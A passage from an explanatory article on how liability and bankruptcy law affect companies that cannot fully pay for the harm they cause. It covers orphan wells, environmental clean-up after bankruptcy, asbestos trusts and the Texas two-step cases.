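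In Texas, insurers charged more to firms with bad safety records, and the firms with the worst records tended to leave. The average producer could therefore have become safer even if no individual firm changed its behavior. This makes the Texas study good evidence that judgment-proof firms had been causing extra harm, but weaker evidence about how much a given firm's care depends on what it can lose. Akey and Appel's study of the *Bestfoods* ruling is better evidence on the second point because it followed the same plants before and after the ruling.

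This also helps explain why the effects in Texas were so much larger. *Bestfoods* mattered only when a clean-up bill exceeded a subsidiary's assets, and other environmental rules continued to apply. Many Texas producers, by contrast, had almost nothing to lose before the rule.

Texas still has nearly 8,900 orphan wells, however, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Producers that post bonds for individual wells pay $2 per foot of depth, while plugging costs about $16 per foot, according to Oil & Gas Watch. For a 5,000-foot well, the bond is $10,000 and plugging costs about $80,000, so the owner may still gain by abandoning the well once it is exhausted.

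Larger companies can avoid the same bill by selling their old wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and low-value wells tend to go to smaller firms. Five years after a transfer, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had kept the same operator. The gap was widest when the buyer was small.

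An innocent explanation for some of these sales is that small firms have lower costs and can profitably keep a weak well going for longer. That would explain why wells sold to small firms are more likely to remain in production, but it is a weaker explanation for why so many wells stay unplugged after production has stopped.

### When clean-up duties survive bankruptcy

A company can also use bankruptcy to escape the cost of its pollution. In 1985, the Supreme Court let a man named Kovacs do this after Ohio had ordered him to clean up a waste site. The justices treated the order as a debt because the state was, in effect, seeking money from him to pay for the work.

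Apex Oil went through Chapter 11 in the late 1980s, and the government later sued its successor over a site that Apex had contaminated before the bankruptcy. The government relied on the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a waste law that lets it demand a clean-up but not payment instead. A district court held in 2008 that such an order was not a debt and therefore survived bankruptcy. The appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed in 2009.

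The decision made pollution more expensive for lenders as well as owners, because a bankrupt company would have to pay for the clean-up before repaying its lenders. The legal scholar Michael Ohlrogge studied companies that operated only in the Seventh Circuit. NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy* reports that they cut toxic releases at their own sites by 12–30%, and that many of their lenders added stricter terms about waste to their loans. However, Starks, commenting on later research, put the sample at only 55 firms.

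*Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) covers 563 public companies nationwide. Among companies close to bankruptcy, it compares heavy emitters of the chemicals covered by the waste law with light ones. After the ruling, the heavy emitters paid more to borrow, did more to prevent pollution and released less of those chemicals. Their releases of other chemicals did not change, and neither did the emissions of financially healthy companies.

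The two studies are hard to reconcile. Only courts in the Seventh Circuit had to follow the appeals court, and Starks questioned whether the evidence justified using companies from elsewhere. Comparing the Seventh Circuit with other regions understates the effect if companies everywhere responded to the ruling. If they did not, something else must explain the national results. Lehman Brothers collapsed seven weeks after the district court ruled, and lenders became nervous about every weak company. That could explain much of the rise in borrowing costs, but not why companies cut emissions of only the chemicals that the ruling affected.

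A 1996 law went in the other direction, making it harder to hold secured lenders liable for their borrowers' pollution. According to Chen and colleagues, the economist Aymeric Bellon found that borrowers in the affected region then polluted more, broke more environmental rules and did less to prevent pollution.

### Companies running out of money

In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 companies that had permits to release pollutants into American waterways and eventually went bankrupt. He matched each of their facilities with five similar ones whose owners did not go bankrupt. As the companies approached bankruptcy, they exceeded their permitted limits about 50% more often than they had four or more years earlier. Violations of at least twice the limit rose by about 75% in the last two years before bankruptcy. After the companies filed, violations quickly fell to their earlier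 level, and they stayed there at the companies that reorganized.

This is the opposite of the excessive care that Beard thought some nearly insolvent firms might take. But it only partly tests the judgment-proof problem, because a company short of cash may put off repairs even if it would have to pay for all the damage. Ohlrogge found that compliance worsened most in companies with the least capital and in those with the least cash. Compliance improved after companies filed for bankruptcy, and the improvement was clearly related only to how short of cash they had been. Bankruptcy directly eases a cash shortage, since the automatic stay stops old creditors from collecting and new lenders can provide money for maintenance.

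Bankruptcy also shifts control toward creditors, who have more to lose from new fines than shareholders whose stake is nearly worthless. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the study cannot separate their effects.

Financial trouble does not always have this effect. Ohlrogge discusses a 1989 study that found no rise in safety violations at nuclear power plants as their credit ratings worsened. Regulators watch nuclear plants much more closely than most factories, which gives operators less opportunity to neglect safety.

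### Do customers protect themselves?

In all of these studies, the people harmed are mostly not the company's customers. A family whose well water a driller contaminates never bought anything from the driller, so it cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere. People who buy a dangerous product can, which may give a judgment-proof manufacturer a reason to be careful that a judgment-proof polluter lacks.

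The heater company shows how strong this reason can be. With $40 million in assets, it would save only $2 million in expected damages by spending $3 million on better wiring, so it doesn't install the wiring. But suppose the fires hurt only its customers, who know about the wiring and know that the company couldn't compensate them fully. They would bear $60 million of the harm themselves, so cutting the chance of fires from 10% to 5% would lower their expected losses from $6 million to $3 million, and together they would pay $3 million more for the safer heaters.

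| What customers know | Extra revenue from safer heaters | Saving in damages | Cost of wiring | Does the company install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the risk | None | $2 million | $3 million | No |
| That such heaters are dangerous on average | None | $2 million | $3 million | No |
| Which heaters have the better wiring | $3 million | $2 million | $3 million | Yes |

If customers know only that heaters in general are dangerous, they will pay less for every heater. That may drive the company out of business, but it doesn't reward better wiring. To reward it, customers need a way to tell safe products from dangerous ones, such as a trustworthy testing label.

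Customers also need to bear a large enough part of the harm. Fires spread to neighbors and injure tenants and guests, who had no say in the purchase. With these numbers, the company installs the wiring only if more than a third of the harm falls on customers who can recognize the safer heaters.

Customers can learn from experience when a product causes injuries soon after they buy it. If heaters catch fire in their first winter, sales collapse by the second, and the owners lose future profits even if the victims collect little in court. A company with a valuable brand has a lot to lose, much more than a company that can sell the same product under a new name, as happened when Bryco's pistols reappeared under the Jimenez name.

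The evidence on whether customers can restrain a struggling company is limited. Akey and Appel cite research in which financial distress affected product quality and worker safety, even though customers and employees deal with the company by choice. This suggests that having a choice does not fully protect them, although worse products are not necessarily dangerous.

Latent hazards remove most of customers' protection. If an illness takes thirty years to appear, buyers cannot learn from one another's injuries in time, and the product may have left the market before anyone connects it with the disease. Even a buyer who suspected the danger would have to guess whether the company would still have money decades later. Its owners can sell or spin off the business long after the product was sold, as Kerr-McGee did with decades-old liabilities.

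If neither the manufacturer nor its customers know about a danger, the manufacturer has no reason to prevent it, however much money it has. The incentive to take too little care is greatest when the manufacturer knows more than its customers and expects to have paid out the profits to its owners before customers find out. Buyers are then in much the same position as people living near a polluting plant.

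Workers are in an even weaker position, because their employers choose the materials. A shipyard could compare the price of asbestos insulation with that of other materials before buying it, but the workers who installed it breathed the dust.

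## How did asbestos lawsuits end in bankruptcy?

Tens of millions of Americans, including shipyard workers, were exposed to asbestos dust on the job. Doctors had recognized by 1900 that the dust caused asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that can be fatal. By 1960, researchers had linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, chest or abdomen that usually kills within two years of diagnosis. Yet American asbestos use did not peak until 1973, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011). The research organization RAND concluded in a 2005 monograph that the dangers were known well before the Second World War, and that many manufacturers neither warned nor adequately protected their workers.

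Since workers generally could not sue their employers, they sued the companies that made the asbestos products. In 1973, a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against such companies for the first time, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. The court applied strict liability, but the manufacturers' knowledge still mattered because the worker claimed they had failed to warn him of a foreseeable danger. In the early cases, workers' lawyers produced evidence that manufacturers had known about the dangers and concealed them.

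RAND estimates that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002. Symptoms often take about 40 years to appear, so people who had worked in wartime shipyards were falling ill in the 1980s. Conditions other than cancer made up about 80% of claims in the 1980s and more than 90% by the late 1990s, and many of these claimants could still work and live normally. They had a reason to sue early, because in many states the time limit starts once a person has a recognized injury, such as scarring around the lungs. Anyone who waited to see whether the injury got worse could lose the right to sue.

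### Johns-Manville

Johns-Manville, the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for Chapter 11 in August 1982, while it could still pay its bills. The bankruptcy judge wrote that the reason for filing was "not a present inability to meet debts" but the injury claims the company expected. Two smaller asbestos companies had filed earlier, but Manville's reorganization became the model for those that followed.

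Many of the people Manville had harmed were not yet ill and had no claim to bring, so an ordinary reorganization could not resolve its asbestos liability. The plan therefore created a trust to pay both present and future claimants. The judge also issued a channeling injunction, which barred both groups from suing the reorganized company and sent their claims to the trust.

RAND values the trust's original assets at about $3.15 billion, including $1.8 billion in bonds, $695 million from insurers and 80% of the company's stock, worth $454 million. The trust was also to receive 20% of the company's profits starting in 1992. Austern (2002), testifying to the Senate on the trust's behalf, gave a lower figure of $2.05 billion in 1988 dollars. Much of the difference probably comes from the bonds, which would pay out over many years.

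Manville's bankruptcy plan estimated its total liability at about $2 billion, including 50,000 to 100,000 future claims. If that estimate had been right, the company would not have been judgment-proof. The trust promised to pay every claim in full and began paying in 1988. Within two years it had spent so much that Judge Jack Weinstein halted payments to all but the most urgent cases. Payments resumed in 1995 at 10% of each claim's value, and the trust cut this to 5% in 2001.

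The trust had received more than 690,000 claims by September 2005, according to Lederer (2005). That is nearly four times the sum of the 76,000 claims pending at the time of the plan and the highest estimate of future claims. By then the trust had paid out $3.4 billion and had about $1.7 billion left. Motley Rice, a law firm that represents asbestos victims, says the trust had paid over $5 billion to more than a million people as of 2026.

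The forecasts failed mainly because more people filed claims than expected, not because more people fell ill. RAND compared a well-known 1982 projection of mesothelioma cases with the estimated number of cases in five of the years from 1977 to 1997, and the two were very close. Whether Manville could pay for the harm therefore depended largely on how many people with mild injuries would seek compensation, which its 1982 accounts could not have shown.

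Delay harmed some claimants as much as the cuts did. Between Manville's filing in 1982 and the return of regular payments in 1995, the trust paid claims freely for only about two years. Most people with mesothelioma at the time of the filing would have died before the first payment.

### The 1994 law

Other asbestos companies wanted the same protection, but it was uncertain whether an injunction could bind people who had not yet fallen ill. Congress settled this in 1994 by adding section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code. A company can send all its present and future asbestos claims to a trust if it meets several conditions, including these:

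- At least 75% of the current claimants who vote must approve the plan, a higher bar than for other Chapter 11 plans.
- The court must appoint a representative to protect the interests of future claimants.
- The trust must be likely to pay present and future claims of a similar kind in much the same way.
- The trust must own a majority of the company's voting shares, or have the right to take them in specified circumstances.

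The voting rule gives law firms with thousands of current clients considerable power. In a "prepackaged" bankruptcy, the company negotiates with those firms before it files, and once it has enough votes it can hope to finish in three to six months. Reorganization took an average of six years in 11 major asbestos bankruptcies that RAND examined.

This speed may harm future victims. A company can offer current claimants a generous settlement in return for their votes, which leaves less for people who fall ill later. The representative is supposed to prevent this, but future claimants cannot vote. The rule also gives law firms a reason to sign up many people with minor injuries, since each counts toward the 75%.

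### How a trust pays a claim

The bankrupt company and its insurers usually fund the trust, often in part with a large block of the company's own stock. Trustees invest the money and oversee the payment of claims. A committee represents current claimants, and the representative from the bankruptcy case continues to act for future ones. The trustees generally need the consent of both to make significant changes, such as altering the share of each claim that the trust pays.

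A claimant has to show the trust a diagnosis and evidence of contact with the company's products. Someone who worked in a shipyard 40 years ago might use Social Security records to prove employment there and a coworker's testimony to show which insulation the yard used. GAO found that 97–98% of claims go through an expedited review, which assigns a standard value to each disease. The rest get an individual review, which can consider factors such as dependents and pain. A claimant who rejects the trust's offer can go to arbitration and, if that fails, sue the trust.

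Celotex, a maker of roofing and building products, filed for bankruptcy in 1990. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust sets its standard claim values to reflect what the company paid in settlements before then. The trust's *Scheduled Values for the Celotex Asbestos Trust* lists $130,000 for mesothelioma, with a maximum of $325,000 for the most serious and best-documented cases. The trust currently pays 7% of a claim's value, so someone with a typical mesothelioma claim receives $9,100, or about $6,800 after paying a lawyer 25%.

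Claimants can also choose a slightly smaller fixed sum. The amounts in the table come from the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023), which also announced the latest cut in the payment percentage, from 8% to 7%.

| Disease | Standard value | Payment at 7% | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | $130,000 | $9,100 | $8,880 |
| Cancers other than mesothelioma and lung cancer | $26,000 | $1,820 | $1,580 |
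| Scarring around both lungs | $8,000 | $560 | $520 |

The percentage is low because the trust has to save money for people who are not yet ill. In simplified form, it is

payment percentage = money available for claims ÷ value of all present and future claims

The Celotex trust began with about $1.13 billion. The company estimated claims at $7.28 billion, including $1.38 billion for people who had already filed. Paying those people in full would have left nothing for the 814,000 future claimants the company expected. The fund equaled 15.5% of all expected claims. Investment income adds to what a trust can pay, while running costs and unexpected claims reduce it. By 2001, the share of each claim that the Celotex trust paid had fallen to 10%.

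Seven percent is low even for an asbestos trust, though not exceptional. The median across trusts was 25% in a 2010 RAND study, and the Leslie Controls, Inc. Asbestos Personal Injury Trust has paid 6.25% since July 2025. Victims can receive more in total than a single trust pays, because someone who worked with several companies' products can claim from several trusts and sue companies that are still solvent. RAND found no research comparing total payments with victims' financial losses.

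### How much the companies could pay

The first eight asbestos companies to complete a reorganization with a trust could cover very different shares of their expected liability. The table uses RAND's figures to compare each trust's initial value with the claims the company expected.

| Company | Trust's initial value | Expected claims | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns-Manville | $3,154 million | about $2,000 million | over 100% |
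| National Gypsum | $815 million | $857 million | 95% |
| EaglePicher | $642 million | $2,503 million | 26% |
| Amatex | $16 million | $80 million | 20% |
| Celotex | $1,131 million | $7,280 million | 16% |
| Forty-Eight Insulations | $56 million | $437 million | 13% |
| UNR | $150 million | $2,050 million | 7% |
| H.K. Porter | $92 million | $2,020 million | 5% |

Six of the eight appear to have been deeply judgment-proof, although the figures somewhat overstate this because other creditors also took a share of the companies' value. UNR's trust, for example, received only 63% of the company's stock. The two companies that seemed able to pay in full also fell short. Manville's trust was soon paying 10% of the value of claims, and the body that handled National Gypsum's claims went bankrupt in 2002, a few months after the company agreed to contribute another $347 million.

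Some companies also tried to move assets out of claimants' reach, as Cape Industries did in England. In 1986 Raymark Industries, which was in severe financial trouble, created a subsidiary called Raytech. After several complicated transactions, Raytech owned Raymark's only two profitable divisions and none of its asbestos liabilities. A court ruled in 1988 that Raytech was liable for Raymark's asbestos claims, but Raytech filed for bankruptcy and fought the ruling for another decade. In 2002 the trust for its victims was still not ready.

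Celotex's victims tried to pierce the corporate veil and hold the group that had once owned the company liable. Early rulings suggested that they would lose, but the group agreed to pay $375 million to end the litigation. The judge approved the settlement because continuing the case could have crippled the group's businesses. Even a weak veil-piercing claim can therefore lead to a large settlement if the parent badly needs the litigation to end.

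### The total bill

By 2011, about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos, according to GAO. From 2000 to 2011, the number of asbestos trusts grew from 16 to 60, and their total assets grew from $4.2 billion to $36.8 billion. By the end of 2010, trusts had paid at least $17.5 billion on about 3.3 million claims, an average of about $5,300 per claim. There are far fewer victims than claims because one person can file with many trusts.

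Lawsuits had cost much more. RAND estimated that defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on asbestos claims by the end of 2002. About $21 billion went to their own legal costs and $19 billion to claimants' lawyers and expenses. The remaining $30 billion, or 42%, reached the claimants. Their share had risen from about 34% in the 1980s and early 1990s to 46% in later years. Trusts may be cheaper to deal with than courts, but claimants benefit only if their lawyers charge less.

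Asbestos claims continue. AM Best, which rates insurers, reported in December 2025 that the insurance industry's newly recorded asbestos losses rose 37.3% in 2024 to $1.5 billion, the highest in five years.

### How the claims reached more distant companies

Each bankruptcy gave claimants and their lawyers a reason to look for someone else to sue. The automatic stay halted cases against the bankrupt company, often for years, and the trust that eventually took over the company's asbestos claims paid only part of each one.

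In states with joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible. Suppose a pipefitter wins $1 million, and the jury finds an insulation manufacturer 90% responsible and a pump manufacturer 10%. If both are solvent, the pump manufacturer ends up paying $100,000. If the insulation manufacturer's trust pays only 10% of its $900,000 share, the pipefitter gets $90,000 from the trust and can collect the other $910,000 from the pump manufacturer. Many states have restricted this rule, which leaves more of the shortfall with the victim, but lawyers in those states still have a reason to sue additional companies.

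RAND counted one asbestos-related bankruptcy in the 1970s, 20 in the 1980s, 15 in the 1990s and 37 between 2000 and mid-2004. Filings accelerated after the Supreme Court rejected two large settlements meant to cover future victims, one in 1997 and the other in 1999. Claims surged, many of the main defendants filed for bankruptcy, and lawyers demanded more from companies that had been minor defendants.

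At least 8,400 companies and other organizations had been sued over asbestos by the end of 2002. Early claims came mostly from people who had worked in places such as shipyards, asbestos factories and construction sites. Later claims often came from workers in textiles, paper, glass or food production, who typically had not handled asbestos but had breathed air that contained it. Plaintiffs eventually sued corporate groups that could pay the claims in full. Some of these groups put units such as Bestwall, DBMP and Aldrich Pump into bankruptcy, and Johnson & Johnson did the same with a unit that faced claims over its talc.

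Suing more companies can raise the total that today's victims receive, but RAND's *Links Between Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts, Tort Cases Examined* (2011) warns that higher payments to current claimants could leave the trusts with less for future ones. This matters most to people who were exposed only to bankrupt companies' products, because they have nobody else to claim from.

### The Dalkon Shield and breast implants

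Two manufacturers of other products also used bankruptcy to handle mass torts, and their claimants did better than most asbestos victims. The drug company A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, in the early 1970s. The device caused pelvic infections that left many women infertile and killed some. Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and a judge estimated the claims at about $2.5 billion. American Home Products, a much larger drug company, bought Robins in 1989 and provided most of the money for a trust.

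The trust paid its settlements in full and had a surplus to share among claimants. However, many women had accepted a few hundred dollars in return for providing little evidence, so being paid in full did not mean they were fully compensated for the harm. Robins's shareholders also received stock in American Home Products. Since shareholders are paid last, this suggests that Robins was worth more than its estimated debts, even if it could not have raised $2.5 billion in cash alone.

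Dow Corning, a joint venture of Dow Chemical and Corning, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995 because of claims over its silicone breast implants. Its reorganization plan didn't take effect until 2004. The company agreed to provide up to $2.35 billion in present value, with $1.95 billion for women who accepted a settlement and $400 million for those who preferred to sue.

The money appears to have been enough for the promised settlements. In December 2020 an independent assessor projected that about $173 million would be left after all remaining payments and administrative costs, according to *In Re: Settlement Facility* by the supervising judge, Hood (2021). But some women were still waiting for the last part of their settlement, a premium of 20% for disease claims or 25% for ruptured implants. The claimants' committee said many had died before receiving it. The company, now called Dow Silicones,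 opposed paying the rest then because it considered the claims data unreliable.

According to *Respondent Dow Silicones Corporation's Brief in Opposition* (Greenspan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), the company's obligation to fund the settlement ended in December 2024. In the Korean Claimants' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), more than 2,600 South Koreans say that the settlement program approved their claims but paid them nothing or too little, partly because of a requirement to confirm their addresses. The company replies that the same rules applied to everyone and that over half of these claimants received their basic payments. A federal appeals court has rejected their claim of discrimination.

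Dow Corning was probably able to pay. In 2006, a federal appeals court treated it as solvent in a dispute over how much interest it owed its lenders. There is also more doubt about whether its implants caused the harm. Implants can rupture, but a 1999 Institute of Medicine review found no good evidence that they caused the immune system diseases behind many of the lawsuits.

The trusts for both products also had an easier task than the asbestos trusts. Robins had sold its device for only a few years, most injuries appeared fairly quickly, and women usually knew or could find out which device they had used. A court could therefore set a deadline for claims and estimate the total. An asbestos trust has to plan for workers who may not fall ill for decades and may never have known which company made the insulation they handled.

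### Did the lawsuits deter anyone?

One view is that asbestos liability came too late to change what manufacturers did. By the time of *Borel*, people had been breathing asbestos dust for decades, and many of the managers responsible must have retired or died before the largest bills arrived. American asbestos use fell after 1973, but the federal government had already begun to regulate workplace safety under a 1970 law, so the decline is poor evidence of the lawsuits' effect.

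Even managers who foresaw the lawsuits would have had little financial reason to act. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 million payment due in 40 years is equivalent to about $22,000 today. If the company also expects to cover only 15% of its claims, as with Celotex, the figure drops to about $3,300. Most of this reduction comes from the delay, so requiring such a company to hold enough assets would not be enough on its own to make it careful.

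The other view is that the bankruptcies warned later manufacturers. Owners lost heavily, since the trusts took 80% of Manville's stock, 97.4% of EaglePicher's and all of Celotex's. A 2002 study by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues, which RAND cites, estimated that asbestos bankruptcies had eliminated 52,000 to 60,000 jobs. A manager who remembers these cases has a reason to investigate early signs that a product causes disease.

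Some evidence suggests that companies responded to mass torts, but it does not clearly show that they made safer products. In the 1990s several suppliers stopped selling materials for medical implants because they feared lawsuits, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect such suppliers. Leaving a market is a form of deterrence, but it can deprive patients of useful devices. Other companies may have moved their hazardous work elsewhere, as Ringleb and Wiggins argued in explaining why small firms entered hazardous industries in the 1970s.

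The spread of claims also made liability a weaker deterrent. RAND points out that executives have no reason to change their behavior if they think it has little to do with their liability. A food company that pays because the insulation manufacturers have gone bankrupt learns little about making its own products safer.

The view that liability came too late is better supported for asbestos itself. The evidence that liability changed how later manufacturers behaved is mostly indirect, and some of them drew a different lesson from Manville. According to RAND, even companies not facing bankruptcy came to see Manville's trust as a way to cap what they would have to pay.

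## Can a solvent company use bankruptcy to limit what it pays?

Georgia-Pacific, an American maker of paper and building products, could afford to pay its asbestos claims in 2017. But that year it moved them to a unit called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy while Georgia-Pacific did not. Lawyers call this maneuver the Texas two-step, and Georgia-Pacific was the first company to try it. By June 2026 Bestwall had been in bankruptcy for nearly nine years, according to Law360's *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11*.

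A solvent company has the money to pay claims, so it can save only by paying later or paying less. Bankruptcy may help it do both. The automatic stay postpones the lawsuits, and a reorganization plan can replace jury awards with fixed payments from a trust. The company also avoids punitive damages, which juries add to punish a defendant.

### How the two-step works

Georgia-Pacific began with a divisional merger, a Texas procedure that splits one company into two. The old company ceases to exist, and its managers decide which new company gets each asset and each debt. Creditors have no vote, and Texas law does not treat the division as a transfer of assets. One new company kept the Georgia-Pacific name and the main business, while the other, Bestwall, got the asbestos claims.

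CertainTeed, a maker of pipe, roofing and other building products, followed the same pattern in October 2019. Niemeyer and King (2026), federal appeals judges who disagreed about the case, describe the division in *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC*. CertainTeed became a Texas company at nine in the morning and split in two about half an hour later. By one in the afternoon, neither of the new companies was still a Texas company.

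The new CertainTeed kept 97% of the assets. The other company, DBMP, received all the asbestos claims, $25 million in cash and the shares of a siding business worth about $150 million. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina noted that DBMP got no employees and no operations. DBMP's $175 million would have covered less than two years of the old company's asbestos costs.

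A company in that condition looks insolvent, and its creditors could attack the division as a fraudulent transfer. The new CertainTeed therefore signed a funding agreement promising to pay DBMP's asbestos claims, whether or not DBMP was in bankruptcy, as well as the costs of the bankruptcy. The promise had no upper limit, and DBMP would never have to repay the money. Georgia-Pacific had made a similar promise to Bestwall.

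Bestwall then became a North Carolina company and filed for Chapter 11 there on November 2, 2017. DBMP did the same in January 2020.

The automatic stay normally protects only the company that files, so claimants might still have sued Georgia-Pacific. The bankruptcy judge issued an injunction to stop them, and the appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes North Carolina, upheld it in 2023. DBMP's injunction protects the new CertainTeed, its affiliates and the old company's distributors. The judge reasoned that if people could sue CertainTeed over the same injuries, DBMP's bankruptcy would achieve nothing.

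Individual claimants cannot sue to undo the division either, because the right to bring that claim belongs to the bankrupt company's creditors as a group. In DBMP's bankruptcy, the judge later allowed the committee representing claimants to pursue it.

This arrangement gives the solvent company the main benefit of bankruptcy without most of the burdens. In *Brief of the Asbestos Creditors' Committees in the DBMP and Aldrich Bankruptcies*, Maclay, Liesemer and colleagues, lawyers for claimants in two of these cases, write that the company does not have to report its finances to the bankruptcy court or ask permission to borrow or sell assets. They add that it pays its suppliers as usual and can pay dividends while asbestos claimants wait, although creditors normally come before shareholders.

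Since Bestwall filed for bankruptcy, Georgia-Pacific's value has grown by more than $7 billion and its parent, Koch, has received billions of dollars in dividends, according to court filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *'Two-Step' Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices* (2026).

Johns-Manville, which defenders of the two-step often cite, could also pay its bills when it filed, but it put its whole business into bankruptcy, and its shareholders lost most of their stock. The 1994 law still requires an asbestos trust to have a right to most of a company's voting shares, but in a two-step the shell's shares can satisfy that condition, so the owner of Georgia-Pacific can keep it.

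### Johnson & Johnson's three attempts

Johnson & Johnson used the two-step in 2021 for claims that asbestos in its talc powder had caused cancer. Three years earlier, a Missouri jury had awarded 22 women $4.69 billion, which an appeals court cut to about $2.1 billion. The company's new unit, LTL Management, filed in North Carolina like Bestwall, but a judge moved the case to New Jersey, where Johnson & Johnson has its headquarters. New Jersey is in the Third Circuit, which applies a different test.

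In January 2023, the Third Circuit ordered LTL's case dismissed. It held that a company files in good faith only if it is in financial distress. LTL was not in distress, because it had a funding agreement worth at least $61.5 billion, far more than the talc claims were likely to cost. Johnson & Johnson had agreed to this funding partly to show that the division did not cheat creditors, but the funding also meant that LTL did not need bankruptcy.

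LTL filed again about two hours after its first case ended. This time it had a less generous funding agreement and offered claimants $8.9 billion over 25 years. A judge dismissed the second case in July 2023, again because LTL was not in financial distress.

Johnson & Johnson's third attempt used another new unit, Red River Talc, which filed in Texas in 2024. The company said most claimants had already voted to accept the unit's plan. Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan on March 31, 2025. He found serious flaws in the voting, including lawyers who had voted for clients without proper authority. The plan would also have released companies that were not in bankruptcy from claims by people who had not really agreed to give them up.

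Johnson & Johnson said it would return to the ordinary courts, where it soon faced large verdicts. In October 2025 a Los Angeles jury awarded $966 million to the family of a woman who had died of mesothelioma. In December a Baltimore jury awarded more than $1.5 billion to a woman with the same disease. The company, which maintains that its talc is safe and contains no asbestos, said it would challenge both verdicts.

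Nearly all of that money was punitive damages, which judges often cut sharply. But if the two awards stood, they would equal more than a quarter of the $8.9 billion LTL had offered to tens of thousands of people. The size of such awards helps explain why some claimants' lawyers prefer jury trials and why the company tried three times to avoid them.

The earplug litigation against the manufacturer 3M also ended outside bankruptcy. 3M had put a subsidiary, Aearo, into Chapter 11 because of claims that its military earplugs failed to protect soldiers' hearing. According to Maclay and colleagues, an Indiana judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled less than three months later. The settlement shows that a company can settle a mass tort without a bankruptcy judge's protection, but it does not prove that dismissal always speeds up payment, because the earplug cases had been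 moving through the courts for years.

### Why the Fourth Circuit lets these cases continue

In the Fourth Circuit, a creditor who wants a case dismissed for bad faith must show both that the company acted in bad faith and that trying to reorganize it would be futile. A rich affiliate's promise of funding makes futility harder to show, because there is plenty of money for a plan, but in the Third Circuit the same promise counts against the company.

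All five of the two-step bankruptcies that Maclay and colleagues list began in the Western District of North Carolina. Besides Bestwall, DBMP and LTL, they are Aldrich Pump and Murray Boiler, which the manufacturers Ingersoll-Rand and Trane created in 2020 to hold their asbestos claims. In each case, the unit holding the claims became a North Carolina company shortly before it filed for bankruptcy. The Third Circuit suggested that the Fourth Circuit's stricter test for dismissal might explain why so many of these cases were filed in North Carolina.

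Bestwall's claimants tried to avoid that test by arguing that federal courts have no power to hear the bankruptcy of a company that can pay its debts. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument in August 2025. Judge Robert King dissented, arguing that when the Constitution gave Congress power over "bankruptcies," the word covered only people who were unable or unwilling to pay. The full court declined to rehear the case.

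The claimants petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court on February 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Georgia-Pacific Unit's Claimants Appeal Bankruptcy to High Court* (2026). Three senators from both parties and a group of bankruptcy professors supported them. The professors compared the case to *Ortiz v. Fibreboard*, one of the two rulings that rejected large asbestos settlements in the 1990s. The settlement in *Ortiz* failed partly because the parties had not shown that there was too little money to pay everyone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the claimants' case on June 1, 2026, which leaves the Fourth Circuit's decision in place but does not mean the justices agree with it.

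The Fourth Circuit's February 2026 decision in *Herlihy* concerned a narrower request. Michael Herlihy had worked for a company that sharpened saw blades from a CertainTeed pipe plant, and he breathed in the asbestos dust on them. Doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma in 2023. Peter Bergrud, who had cut CertainTeed pipe on construction sites, died of the same disease in 2019. Herlihy, his wife and Bergrud's estate asked the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay for their two cases so that state juries could decide how much DBMP owed them. They would then collect the money through the bankruptcy.

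The bankruptcy judge refused both requests. He was certain that if he granted them, thousands more would follow and the reorganization would collapse. The Fourth Circuit upheld his decision by two votes to one.

Niemeyer, writing for the majority, found no evidence of bad faith. DBMP wanted to set up an asbestos trust, and Congress had designed the 1994 law for that purpose. That law does not require a company to be insolvent, whereas Congress does require insolvency when a city files for bankruptcy. Niemeyer also argued that Congress had recognized another kind of distress, in which lenders hesitate to finance a company because nobody knows how many people will fall ill. He wrote that the companies "did not protect one single dollar" from the claims, since the funding agreement had no limit.

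That last argument treats a dollar paid years from now as equal to a dollar paid today. The old company's French parent, Saint-Gobain, did not treat them as equal. It told investors that the bankruptcy would probably take five to eight years, during which all asbestos litigation would stop and the related costs would be suspended.

King quoted this announcement in his dissent, along with the bankruptcy judge's earlier findings. The old CertainTeed was profitable, its assets far exceeded its liabilities, and it was looking for a cheaper way to deal with the claims. It had planned the maneuver since 2018 under the code name Project Horizon. King compared the funding agreement to a cash machine that DBMP could use whenever it liked. He also argued that the law required DBMP to prove its good faith, and that DBMP had offered no evidence of it.

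King makes a good case that two jury trials would not have stopped DBMP from reorganizing, especially since the claimants had agreed to collect through the bankruptcy. But the bankruptcy judge's prediction was reasonable, because about a dozen law firms represent most of the claimants, and any of them could have filed the same request for thousands of clients.

The *Herlihy* majority stressed that it was not deciding whether the two-step is legal or whether DBMP belongs in Chapter 11, because nobody had raised those questions in the appeal. The full court refused to rehear the case in April 2026, and the claimants then petitioned the Supreme Court. In November, Law360's *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step* reported that critics were again asking the justices to review the two-step, citing the circuits' disagreement over financial distress.

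### Is a promise to pay worth anything?

DBMP's claimants can also attack the two-step by arguing that the 2019 division was a fraudulent transfer. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how a court values the funding agreement.

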